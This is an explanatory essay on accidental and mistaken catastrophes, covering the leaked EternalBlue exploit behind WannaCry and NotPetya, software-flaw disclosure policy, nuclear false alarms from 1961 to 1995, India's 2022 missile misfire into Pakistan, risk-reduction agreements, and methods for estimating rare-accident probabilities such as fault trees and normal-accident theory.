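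On 12 May 2017 criminals released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It scrambled files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*, and disrupted British hospitals. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), puts WannaCry's losses at about $4 billion.

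NotPetya followed on 27 June and did more damage. Its makers hid it in updates to a program that about 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims could never recover their files. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with Mimikatz, a publicly available tool that reads passwords from a computer's memory. EternalBlue got it into machines without Microsoft's patch, and the stolen passwords let it spread to patched machines, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole network.

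The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed the tax program on a computer in Odessa. Within minutes NotPetya was crippling its offices worldwide, and 17 of its 76 ports stopped working. About 150 servers controlled access to Maersk's network, and each could restore the others, but NotPetya wiped every one that was online. It was another common-cause failure, since nobody had planned for losing every copy at once. One server in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected its office. Employees flew its data to Britain, and the company rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days.

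Maersk put its losses from the NotPetya attack at $250 million to $300 million, and the White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and the United States had blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian computers had been hit too. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue accounts for only part of the damage. Microsoft had released a patch for newer versions of Windows more than three months before the attack, though some of the oldest versions never got one, and much of the malware's spread inside company networks relied on Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool.

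### Why copying is harder to deal with than theft

Counting the stockpile would reveal a stolen warhead, but an inventory could not have revealed the theft of EternalBlue, because the NSA still had the exploit after the Shadow Brokers obtained a copy. Investigators would have had to notice the copying itself. If the charges against Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, are correct, he took classified material for years before they noticed.

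After the Shadow Brokers published the code, anyone could download it. The release included working tools, so criminals did not have to do the skilled work of turning a flaw into a weapon. CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc* reported that hackers continued to adapt EternalBlue for new attacks.

The owner can only try to make the copies useless. For an exploit, this means repairing the underlying flaw, which depends on millions of people each updating their own computers. Nobody can disarm stolen anthrax or the copied weights of an AI model this way.

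### Whether to keep a flaw secret

A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can keep it secret and exploit it, but its own citizens then remain exposed to anyone else who finds or steals it. If the government tells the manufacturer instead, it eventually loses the ability to exploit the flaw.

For years the NSA used its own internal process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. In 2014 the White House started a new process in which the NSA, the CIA, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies jointly review flaws. In his 2017 article *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, Schneier complained that outsiders did not know whether every flaw went through the process, or whether anyone re-examined old ones.

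In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding whether to keep software flaws secret. An agency that finds a new flaw submits it to a board drawn from ten departments and agencies. The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers exempt some flaws from review.

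Officials defended keeping some flaws secret. Keith Alexander, who ran the NSA until 2014, said the government reported about 90 percent of those it found. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director, called disclosing all of them "unilateral disarmament". Alexander's percentage is a poor measure of risk by itself, though, because one flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited can do more harm than hundreds of minor ones. The NSA told Microsoft about that flaw only after losing control of the tool, when most of its intelligence value had gone. Critics asked what would have happened if the leak had come in 2014, before many American institutions had updated their software.

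The case for keeping a software flaw secret depends heavily on how often other people find it. Two studies from 2017 gave different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 exploits from a private group that developed them. An exploit remained usable for 6.9 years on average, and in a typical year outsiders found and published about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile. *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, analysed more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, phones and other software, and estimated that somebody else finds 15 to 20 percent within a year.

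The NSA held EternalBlue for five years. If the yearly rates stayed constant, the chance that others would find a given flaw in that time would be about 25 percent at RAND's rate and between 56 and 67 percent at Harvard's.

RAND's exploits are closer to what an intelligence agency keeps, but its method missed any flaw that another government had found and kept secret. The Harvard figures come from flaws that researchers reported, which were probably easier to find. The true rate for a secret stockpile may well have been between the two. Neither estimate covers theft, which was how EternalBlue leaked.

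Both studies also describe a time when finding flaws took skilled people weeks or months. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy institute IAPS, describes how quickly AI has changed this. Through most of 2025, researchers reported single- or double-digit numbers of flaws found by AI. In February 2026, a model from the American developer Anthropic found more than 500. In April, the company said its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

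IAPS argues that a stored flaw may lose value as more people find it independently. The argument is plausible, though IAPS gives no measured rate of rediscovery and the count of flaws found comes from Anthropic. A rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent now looks too low for common software. This strengthens the case for disclosing flaws early, at least where owners can install repairs quickly. Where they can't, as in many hospitals and power plants, disclosure also helps attackers find the flaws. According to figures IAPS cites, the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

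A state with enough computing power might stop stockpiling software flaws and use AI to find them when it needs them. It would then have fewer exploits to lose, but a thief who copied the model could use it to find flaws too.

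## How an accident or a false warning could start a war

The accidents described so far did most of their harm close to where they happened. An accident can do far more harm if a rival government mistakes it for an attack, and so can a fault that makes a government's own warning systems show an attack that isn't happening. As Schelling pointed out, war would then follow from a decision, so the outcome depends on what leaders know, how long they have to decide and what they already fear.

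| Step | What happens | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A missile launches by accident, or false data enters a warning system | Whether anyone can stop it, and whether the missile carries a warhead |
| Detection | A rival's radar tracks the missile, or officers see the false data | Whether independent sensors agree |
| Interpretation | Officers and leaders judge whether an attack is under way | Minutes available, political tension, and word from the other side |
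| Response | Forces move to higher readiness, or fire | Whether leaders can reverse the step, and how it looks to the rival |

Interpreting a warning is usually the most hurried step. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a history based on declassified files, says American satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack. One radar system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines near the coast. In October 1979 a warning system falsely reported such a missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. Odom wrote that the incident had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

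Sensors and communications can also fail together if they depend on the same part. In November 1961 the Strategic Air Command lost contact with both the Thule radar and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. Two breakdowns at once seemed so unlikely that the whole alert force prepared for take-off. One failed telephone switch had caused both, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that wants missiles taken off high alert.

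A crisis makes leaders more suspicious and can also weaken the checks on warnings. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a real satellite appeared over the horizon. The radars that should have checked the report were not working, and the unit that normally announced passing satellites had been given other work because of the crisis. NORAD knew the report was false once the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

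In the same crisis, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. Its captain reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo (Scouras, 2021, *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*). Soviet rules required three officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, talked the captain out of it.

One side's response can also alarm the other side and lead it to respond in turn. In 1980 journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing for take-off and raise their own alert, setting off a "chain reaction". An official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

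### India's missile, March 2022

On 9 March 2022, during a routine inspection, an Indian air force crew accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The analyst Frank O'Donnell told South Asian Voices that there were few, if any, cases of one nuclear-armed state accidentally firing a missile into a rival's territory.

Somebody appears to have loaded target coordinates into the BrahMos missile's guidance system, possibly as part of an audit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*. Indian defence sources said a launch also required someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter codes. The missile does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it after launch.

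Pakistan's air force said it had tracked the missile from its launch near Sirsa, in northern India, to Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. The Caravan's *Playing with Fire* gives the flight time as 406 seconds, of which 224 were over Pakistan. Officers therefore had less than four minutes between when the missile crossed the border and when it hit the ground.

The missile had no warhead, but a radar track can't show that. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* reports that an unnamed Pakistani official later described the BrahMos as nuclear-capable. Scientific American says the BrahMos is apparently not designed for nuclear warheads, though India has other cruise missiles that are.

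Pakistan's air force took what it called standard tactical measures. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), reports later emerged that Pakistan had also prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. If those reports are true, the two countries came much closer to fighting than their calm public statements suggested.

India did not promptly warn Pakistan, although the two militaries have a hotline. Pakistan announced the incident on 10 March, and India admitted it only the next day. A call might not have got through before the missile landed, but it could have reached Pakistan while commanders were deciding whether to retaliate. Pakistan then asked India, among other things, why it had waited and whether it kept missiles primed for launch during maintenance, according to the EurAsian Times.

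India's explanation changed over the following months. It first blamed a "technical malfunction", in a statement quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). On 15 March the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the missile system was very reliable and that a formal inquiry would find the cause, PTI (2022) reported. In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedure, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022).

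The most specific account came out in court, because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) quotes the air force as saying the "combat connectors" of live missiles were still attached to a junction box. The air force said the crew knew this but did not stop the commander of the mobile launcher from firing. Sharma claimed he was in no position to prevent the launch.

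Kazmi, a Pakistani analyst, complained that the air force and Indian media had released only selected details of the crew's conduct. An article in South Asia Times suggested the launch might have been intentional, partly because India had been slow to respond. That seems unlikely, since India had nothing to gain from firing one unarmed missile that damaged a wall. India's lawyers told the court that the launch had embarrassed the country and "could have led to a situation of war", The Wire reported. But the connectors alone do not explain how the crew got past the other locks. Pakistan called for a joint investigation, and the Indian government avoided a court martial because it considered the case too sensitive, according to Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*.

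Several things kept the incident from escalating. India and Pakistan were not in a crisis at the time. Only one missile arrived, and it killed nobody and hit no military target. Pakistan saw no Indian troop movements and intercepted none of the radio traffic that would accompany an attack. Senior Pakistani officers at first believed it was a test missile that had veered off course on its way to a firing range in Rajasthan.

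The missing warhead was a safety measure by India, but the calm political climate was luck. USIP argues that the same launch could have been catastrophic in 2019, when India and Pakistan were in a military crisis. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles, reportedly including the BrahMos. A stray missile during that fighting would have looked like another attack.

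### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

A warning system can show an attack when nothing has been launched. The following table lists the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the best-known Soviet one.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | Duration | How officers caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 submarine missiles | Test software reached the live displays | Under six minutes, by the official account | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
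| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at one command centre, 9,000 at another | Faulty NORAD minicomputer | 6 seconds | The display was too brief to be credible |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | Faulty NORAD minicomputer | About 33 minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and NORAD's own screens were clear |
| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | Faulty NORAD minicomputer | 17 minutes | NORAD immediately expressed no confidence in the data |
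| 26 September 1983 (Soviet Union) | Five land-based missiles | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Minutes | The duty officer doubted an attack with so few missiles |

NORAD's computers continuously sent the other command centres a count of incoming missiles, which was normally a string of zeros. The 1980 alarms occurred when a minicomputer that prepared these messages began replacing some zeros with twos, so the other centres' screens showed 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles. NORAD's own screens received their data by a separate route and never showed the false attack, and this discrepancy exposed the error.

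Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the false alert of 3 June to President Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The Strategic Air Command had bomber crews starting their engines within two minutes as a precaution, even though it knew the data were ambiguous. The Pacific Command launched its airborne command post.

Engineers then added a program to recognise the error, but it did not stop the alarm three days later. NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, which greatly reduced the chance that one fault would affect both. Command centres also opened permanent voice lines so officers could quickly tell one another when a display was false. The Pentagon blamed a worn-out 46-cent chip, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests.

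Accounts differ on what caused the 1979 alarm. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats this. The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. Engineers were testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

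It is also unclear how quickly officers recognised the alarm as false. In a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Brown told Carter that officers had spotted inconsistencies within a minute and conclusively rejected the warning in less than six. A later National Security Archive publication says NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the warning appeared. These accounts can hardly both be right, unless NORAD and the Pentagon had reached opposite conclusions.

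Brown also wrote that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went to their highest alert and bombers prepared for take-off, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, gives a similar account. Brown wrote his secret report within days and had access to the command's own records, but he was defending a system he was responsible for. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard.

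The best-known story from these years may combine two alarms. In his memoirs, Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 history dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the numbers better, because the screens that night showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles. But Gates blamed an exercise tape used by mistake, which was the cause of the November alarm. Gates also heard the story from Brzezinski, so his details are less reliable than the official timelines.

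Time reported that Brown assured Carter there was "no chance" of the military taking irreversible action on ambiguous computer data. Sagan thought this too optimistic, because a Soviet missile test might have coincided with the false data, or the alarm might have come at a time of high tension. He also argued that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that the system was badly designed.

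The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy* reproduces a memo that supports Sagan's view of how officials behaved. The memo opposed a study of the warning failures, partly because it could lead to "debates we cannot win". Brown was more candid in private than the memo suggests. He told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Warning systems therefore pose their own always/never dilemma, since officers must always act on a true alarm and never on a false one.

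### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite mistakenly signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Relations between the two countries were very poor, and earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing almost 300 people. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide, and checks found no fault with the satellite. He told his commanders the alarm was false, though he could not yet know this. He acted partly on instinct and partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with only five missiles.

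Petrov's judgment stopped a false warning from going further. People often say he prevented a nuclear war, but it doesn't follow that a launch would otherwise have happened. The Union of Concerned Scientists says in one passage that if he had followed procedure, he would have recommended launching Soviet missiles, and in another that he would have reported an attack. The difference is important because other people would still have had to check a report and decide what to do.

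The alarm is still troubling because the satellite was working properly, so a test would have found no fault. The American alarms contradicted the data from working sensors, but here the false reading came from a working sensor.

### Whether to take missiles off high alert

Critics of high alert argue that the pressure to fire before silos are destroyed makes false warnings more dangerous, because nobody can recall a missile or destroy it in flight. Blair, the former launch officer, thought the danger had grown in the late 1970s, when American planners adopted the option of launching while an attack was still on its way. He believed this weakened an older safeguard of waiting until the attack was confirmed.

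The critics want changes that would make a quick launch physically impossible, and they have a good argument. The longest American alarm in the table lasted about 33 minutes, so a delay of an hour or two would have outlasted every American alarm listed there.

Defenders of high alert dispute how dangerous the false warnings were. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, uses a Senate committee's findings to reject the claim that the warnings nearly led to war. The official record partly supports him, since in 1979 officers never convened the conference that would have brought in the president. But all the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 came in peacetime, and officers had data that contradicted them. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the 1979 display matched what an all-out Soviet attack would look like, as one would expect of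 software written to simulate one.

Defenders of keeping missiles on alert mainly object that missiles taken off alert might have to go back on it in a crisis. Either government could mistake the other's preparations for the start of an attack. The side that was slower to get ready might also be tempted to strike before the other had finished. Narang has the same concern about Pakistan, which would have to assemble its weapons as a war began.

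This objection carries more weight for a country that depends on vulnerable land-based missiles than for one that can retaliate later from submarines hidden at sea. It also applies only to making missiles slow to launch, not to waiting longer before firing them. A government could avoid a race to return to alert by keeping its missiles ready but planning to fire only after nuclear explosions had confirmed an attack. The rival could not verify such a plan, though, and the government would have to accept that it might lose its silos. The United States, with its submarines, could accept that risk more easily than Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles.

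South Asia may be moving towards higher readiness. Most estimates put nearly all Indian warheads in storage, but ThePrint quotes the scholars Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang as saying that India can now release its weapons "within seconds or minutes". If they are right, there would be less time to sort out a misunderstanding after an accident like the one in 2022.

### Agreements to warn the other side

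In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their warning systems if these might create such a risk, and to give notice of test missiles flying beyond their own territory towards the other country. The agreement has no expiry date.

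The system for reporting incidents is meant to calm fears, but it leaves each government to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report. It led to a quarrel in November 1979, when American newspapers reported a false alarm and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials drafted a reply describing his message as "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow answered that this was not satisfactory.

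A false alarm can also happen when notice of a harmless launch doesn't reach radar operators. Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message never reached the Russian radar operators, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Russian satellites then showed no further launches.

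Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. In 1976 they signed a protocol on urgent messages about nuclear incidents, which apparently stayed secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013.

India and Pakistan signed their own accord in 2007 and extended it for five years in 2012 and again in 2017, but its present standing is uncertain. It requires each country to notify the other of an accident with a nuclear weapon that could spread radiation across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. The BrahMos missile launched by accident in 2022 carried no nuclear weapon, so the accord arguably didn't apply. A separate agreement on missile tests covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* suggested that the accident might revive long-dormant proposals for reducing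 nuclear risks. An obvious improvement would be to require immediate notice of any missile that crosses the border, whatever it carries.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had already stopped inspections and data exchanges in 2023, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) explains. Without them, each side knows less about the other's normal activity and may find it harder to tell when a movement of weapons is harmless.

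The treaty also required advance notice of missile tests. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko urged both countries to keep giving notice, because it helps warning crews tell a test from an attack. The practice can continue without New START, since a separate 1988 agreement also requires notice of launches, and Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to that agreement.

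The United States and Russia had not begun talks on a replacement by late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The wars in Ukraine and Iran have made it more likely that an ambiguous event will happen at a tense moment.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nuclear war should never be fought (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*). They also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*. India and Pakistan, whose missiles have the shortest distance to fly, were not part of the declaration.

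## Estimating the odds of a rare accident

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and no false warning has led to nuclear war, so analysts cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. Instead, they calculate how a small risk builds up over many weapons and years, and work out which estimates the clean record rules out. They also break an imagined accident into smaller failures that engineers can test, and they study the occasions when most of the safeguards failed.

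### From one weapon to a whole arsenal

Let p be the chance that one weapon detonates by accident in one year. If a country keeps N weapons for T years, it runs that chance N × T times, and the chance of at least one detonation is:

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

Suppose p is one in ten million and the country keeps 5,000 weapons for 30 years. Over those 150,000 weapon-years, the risk is about 1.5 percent. Borrie points out that most people would not board an airliner with one chance in 1,000, or even one in 10,000, of crashing.

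Scouras notes that any constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to near certainty over enough time. But how long this takes matters a great deal. With the figures above, the chance of a detonation would reach 50 percent after about 1,400 years.

The formula assumes that every weapon carries the same risk every year, but a bomb in a bunker is much safer than one in an aircraft. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the 32 accidents on the Pentagon's list. A realistic calculation would use separate values of p for storage, transport and alert. A government that halves its arsenal but flies the remaining bombs more often may increase its risk of an accident.

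### What a clean record can prove

None of those 32 accidents caused a nuclear detonation. If each accident had a probability p of causing one, the probability of no detonations in all 32 would be (1 − p)^32, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 9 percent. Statisticians call 9 percent the 95 percent upper limit, because 32 accidents without a detonation would be surprising if p were any higher. The record is consistent with any lower value.

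The American limit on the probability that a weapon in an accident will produce a nuclear detonation is one in a million. After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of failure is roughly 3 divided by n, so confirming this target from experience would take about three million accidents without a detonation. Weaver reports that Sandia's safety engineers also saw that, although weapons had survived several fires and crashes, the next accident might be of a kind nobody had seen.

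Even the 9 percent limit is probably too low. In many of the early accidents the fissile core was not in the bomb, so a nuclear explosion was impossible and its absence is not evidence of safety. Bombs in the same crash are not independent trials, so counting each one separately would overstate the number of trials.

A long period of safe storage doesn't prove that the risk is low either. If a country has kept 20,000 weapons for 50 years without a detonation, that is a million weapon-years, which puts the upper limit on p at about three in a million per weapon-year. The risk of a detonation among 5,000 weapons over the next 30 years could then be as high as 36 percent, though it may be far lower.

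A period without accidents is stronger evidence against high risk estimates than against low ones. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who told Congress that the risk of nuclear terrorism was 10 to 20 percent a year. The chance of twelve years without an attack would be only about 7 percent at the higher figure and 28 percent at the lower, so twelve quiet years cast doubt on the 20 percent estimate but not on the 10 percent one.

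### Fault trees and shared failures

Engineers can test parts far more often than weapons have accidents, so they estimate the odds of an accident from the failure rates of parts. Elise Rowan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the method in a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*, edited by Sarah Minot (2015). The analyst draws a **fault tree** with an unwanted outcome, such as a nuclear detonation during an aircraft fire, at the top. Below it are the failures that could lead to it, then the causes of those failures, down to parts and tasks with known failure rates. If any one of several failures would be enough, the analyst adds their chances, which is accurate when they are small. If all of them have to happen, the analyst multiplies their chances.

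About 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to show that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 times. Multiplying the failure rates of two such safeguards then suggests that the pair meets the limit of one in a million, which no test could show directly.

But the second safeguard may be more likely to fail when the first has already failed. The chance that both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. The two safeguards are independent only if the first failure doesn't change the chance that the second fails.

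Suppose each safeguard fails once in 1,000 times, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that disables both:

- Shared failures: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.
- Separate failures that happen to coincide: 0.0009 × 0.0009, or about 0.8 in a million.

The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce it. To keep the shared part below one in a million, fewer than one in 1,000 failures could come from the shared cause.

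Brewer (2009), a Sandia engineer, warns in *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* that multiplying probabilities "requires great confidence in the degree of independence achieved". Brewer (2014), in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, gives two examples of shared failure. In one, a maintenance worker follows a faulty procedure and leaves three identical valves open. In the other, lightning short-circuits one part, melts another and switches a third into an unsafe state. The second kind is harder to foresee because one cause makes each part fail in a different way.

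Analysts rarely have enough data to measure how often safeguards fail together, so they have to judge it. Brewer wants them to support that judgment with physical differences between the safeguards: different materials or types of energy, operation at different times, and barriers between them. He also suggests asking whether changing the signal that unlocks one safeguard would force engineers to redesign another. If it would, the two may not be independent.

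Human error is harder to model in a fault tree than the failure of parts. Rowan cites estimates that human factors contributed to 70 to 90 percent of past accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. She criticises an analysis of a Navy procedure that put the chance of an operator's error at one in a million on the grounds that "the operator is well trained", without supporting data. The American warhead assessments include human error in manufacture and testing, but perhaps not in deployment.

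Rowan also notes that the organisations that assess the weapons' safety are the ones that build and deploy them, so they have an interest in finding the risk low. The National Academies advised against relying on this kind of calculation for break-ins at nuclear sites, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of each method of attack.

The method is still useful for comparing designs and finding weak points. In the Army's assessment of chemical storage at Tooele, it drew attention to a propane tank that managers could keep less full. It is much less reliable as proof that the total risk is below one in a million, because the result depends on which failures the analyst thought of and on judgments about whether those failures are independent.

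### What the military accepted in 1957

Even a perfect estimate would leave open how much risk is acceptable. The best-known early answer is the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957). People often call it the Sandia study, but it came from a military command at Sandia Base, not from the laboratory. It built on the 1955 Army study that compared accidental explosions with natural disasters. The Army had matched American catastrophes of the previous 50 years to the size of bomb that would do similar harm. The Army reasoned that the country could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate, since it had survived those disasters.

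The table gives the accepted peacetime rates as Hellman reports them, with the chance of at least one explosion in ten years:

| Explosive power | Accepted explosions per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 2% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 8% |
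| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 39% |

Together, these rates would allow an accidental nuclear explosion about every 17 years, nearly always of a very small weapon. The 1957 study found the rate allowed for the smallest weapons too high and lowered it.

The study converted a yearly rate for the whole stockpile into a limit for one weapon by multiplying it by the weapon's expected life of ten years and dividing by the number of weapons. Its design goal was a chance below one in ten million per weapon over those ten years. This is ten times stricter than one in ten million per year, and would cut the 1.5 percent in the earlier example to 0.15 percent.

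The study allowed much more risk if meeting this goal made a weapon unusable in war. For large weapons on loaded aircraft or launchers, the limit rose to one in 50,000. The argument, an example of the always/never dilemma, was that a country able to retaliate has to accept some danger. If a country kept 500 large weapons ready in this way for 30 years, the chance of a nuclear detonation could be as high as 3 percent.

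The study acknowledged that the accepted rates were debatable and noted that people tend to see natural disasters as unavoidable but would blame the military for a nuclear one. It also assumed that human error would cause ten times as many detonations as faulty parts, which it described as partly an educated guess.

Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, doubts that deaths from natural disasters are the right benchmark. He also found signs of careless work in the study. He assumed that the study's limit was as many deaths from accidental explosions as from natural disasters, which he put at about 500 a year. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a single explosion of the largest kind would then have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the American population at the time. He thinks this is absurd. He also thinks ten years is far too short a period for judging the risk.

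His calculation of 50 million deaths seems to overlook the study's statement that the peacetime rates are about a tenth of the actual rate of natural disasters, and that only the wartime rates match it. With that correction, his method gives five million deaths, which is believable for a bomb of more than ten megatons on a large city. A stronger objection is that no one can estimate the frequency of a one-in-100,000-year event from 50 years of disasters, so the Army must have extended its curve far beyond its data.

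Hellman also applied the same standard to nuclear war. To meet it, a war that would kill 100 million Americans could have at most a one in 200,000 chance of happening each year. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, he wrote that his preliminary estimate was at least 100 times higher. That estimate is uncertain too, but the comparison shows that even a lenient standard requires a very low probability when the possible harm is so large.

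### Whether organisations can prevent such accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied nuclear power plants and other hazardous technologies, argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. They occur in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where small faults combine in ways that operators neither expect nor understand at the time.

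A fire in an American missile silo in 2008 shows how such a combination can arise. A crew investigating a faulty sensor at F. E. Warren Air Force Base discovered that a fire had broken out five days earlier without anyone noticing. The warhead was unharmed. According to Weaver, the contributing factors were a power interruption, a battery charger leaking hydrogen, poor ventilation, a flammable shotgun case and a great deal of duct tape on the missile's cables. A safety analyst would probably not have put all of these in a fault tree.

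The high-reliability school is more optimistic. Its members argue that good design and management can make even very hazardous work extremely safe, since an organisation can make up for the failings of the people in it. Sagan set out the differences in a table that Borrie reproduces. Its main points are:

| | High reliability | Normal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Leaders put safety first | Safety competes with other aims |
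| Backups | Extra safeguards make up for unreliable parts | Extra safeguards add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Training | Constant practice keeps standards high | Nobody can train for accidents they haven't imagined |
| Learning | Organisations learn from their mistakes | Denial and faulty reporting prevent learning |

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. The close calls he examined showed that the command system had the features the pessimists predicted, although the absence of any accidental war seemed to favour the optimists. He found problems such as drug abuse and mental illness among staff the military had specially screened. He also argued that strict discipline and isolation from civilian life could encourage officers to hide safety problems to protect their service. Borrie adds that the United States kept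 its ageing Titan missiles longer than was safe so that it could bargain with them in arms talks.

Sagan concluded that people who believe the weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it. But Milan quotes him conceding that the military had done better than anyone should have expected, which is awkward for the pessimists. Perrow's theory sets no date by which an accident must happen, so no period without one, however long, can refute it. The optimists' theory is hard to refute too, because they can count every near miss as an accident that the organisation prevented.

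The theory of normal accidents also fits some parts of the nuclear system better than others. Warning and launch systems on high alert are complex and leave little time to correct a mistake. The safety features of a modern warhead are passive, so they work without anyone having to notice the danger or react to it. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about false warnings than about an accidental detonation in storage.

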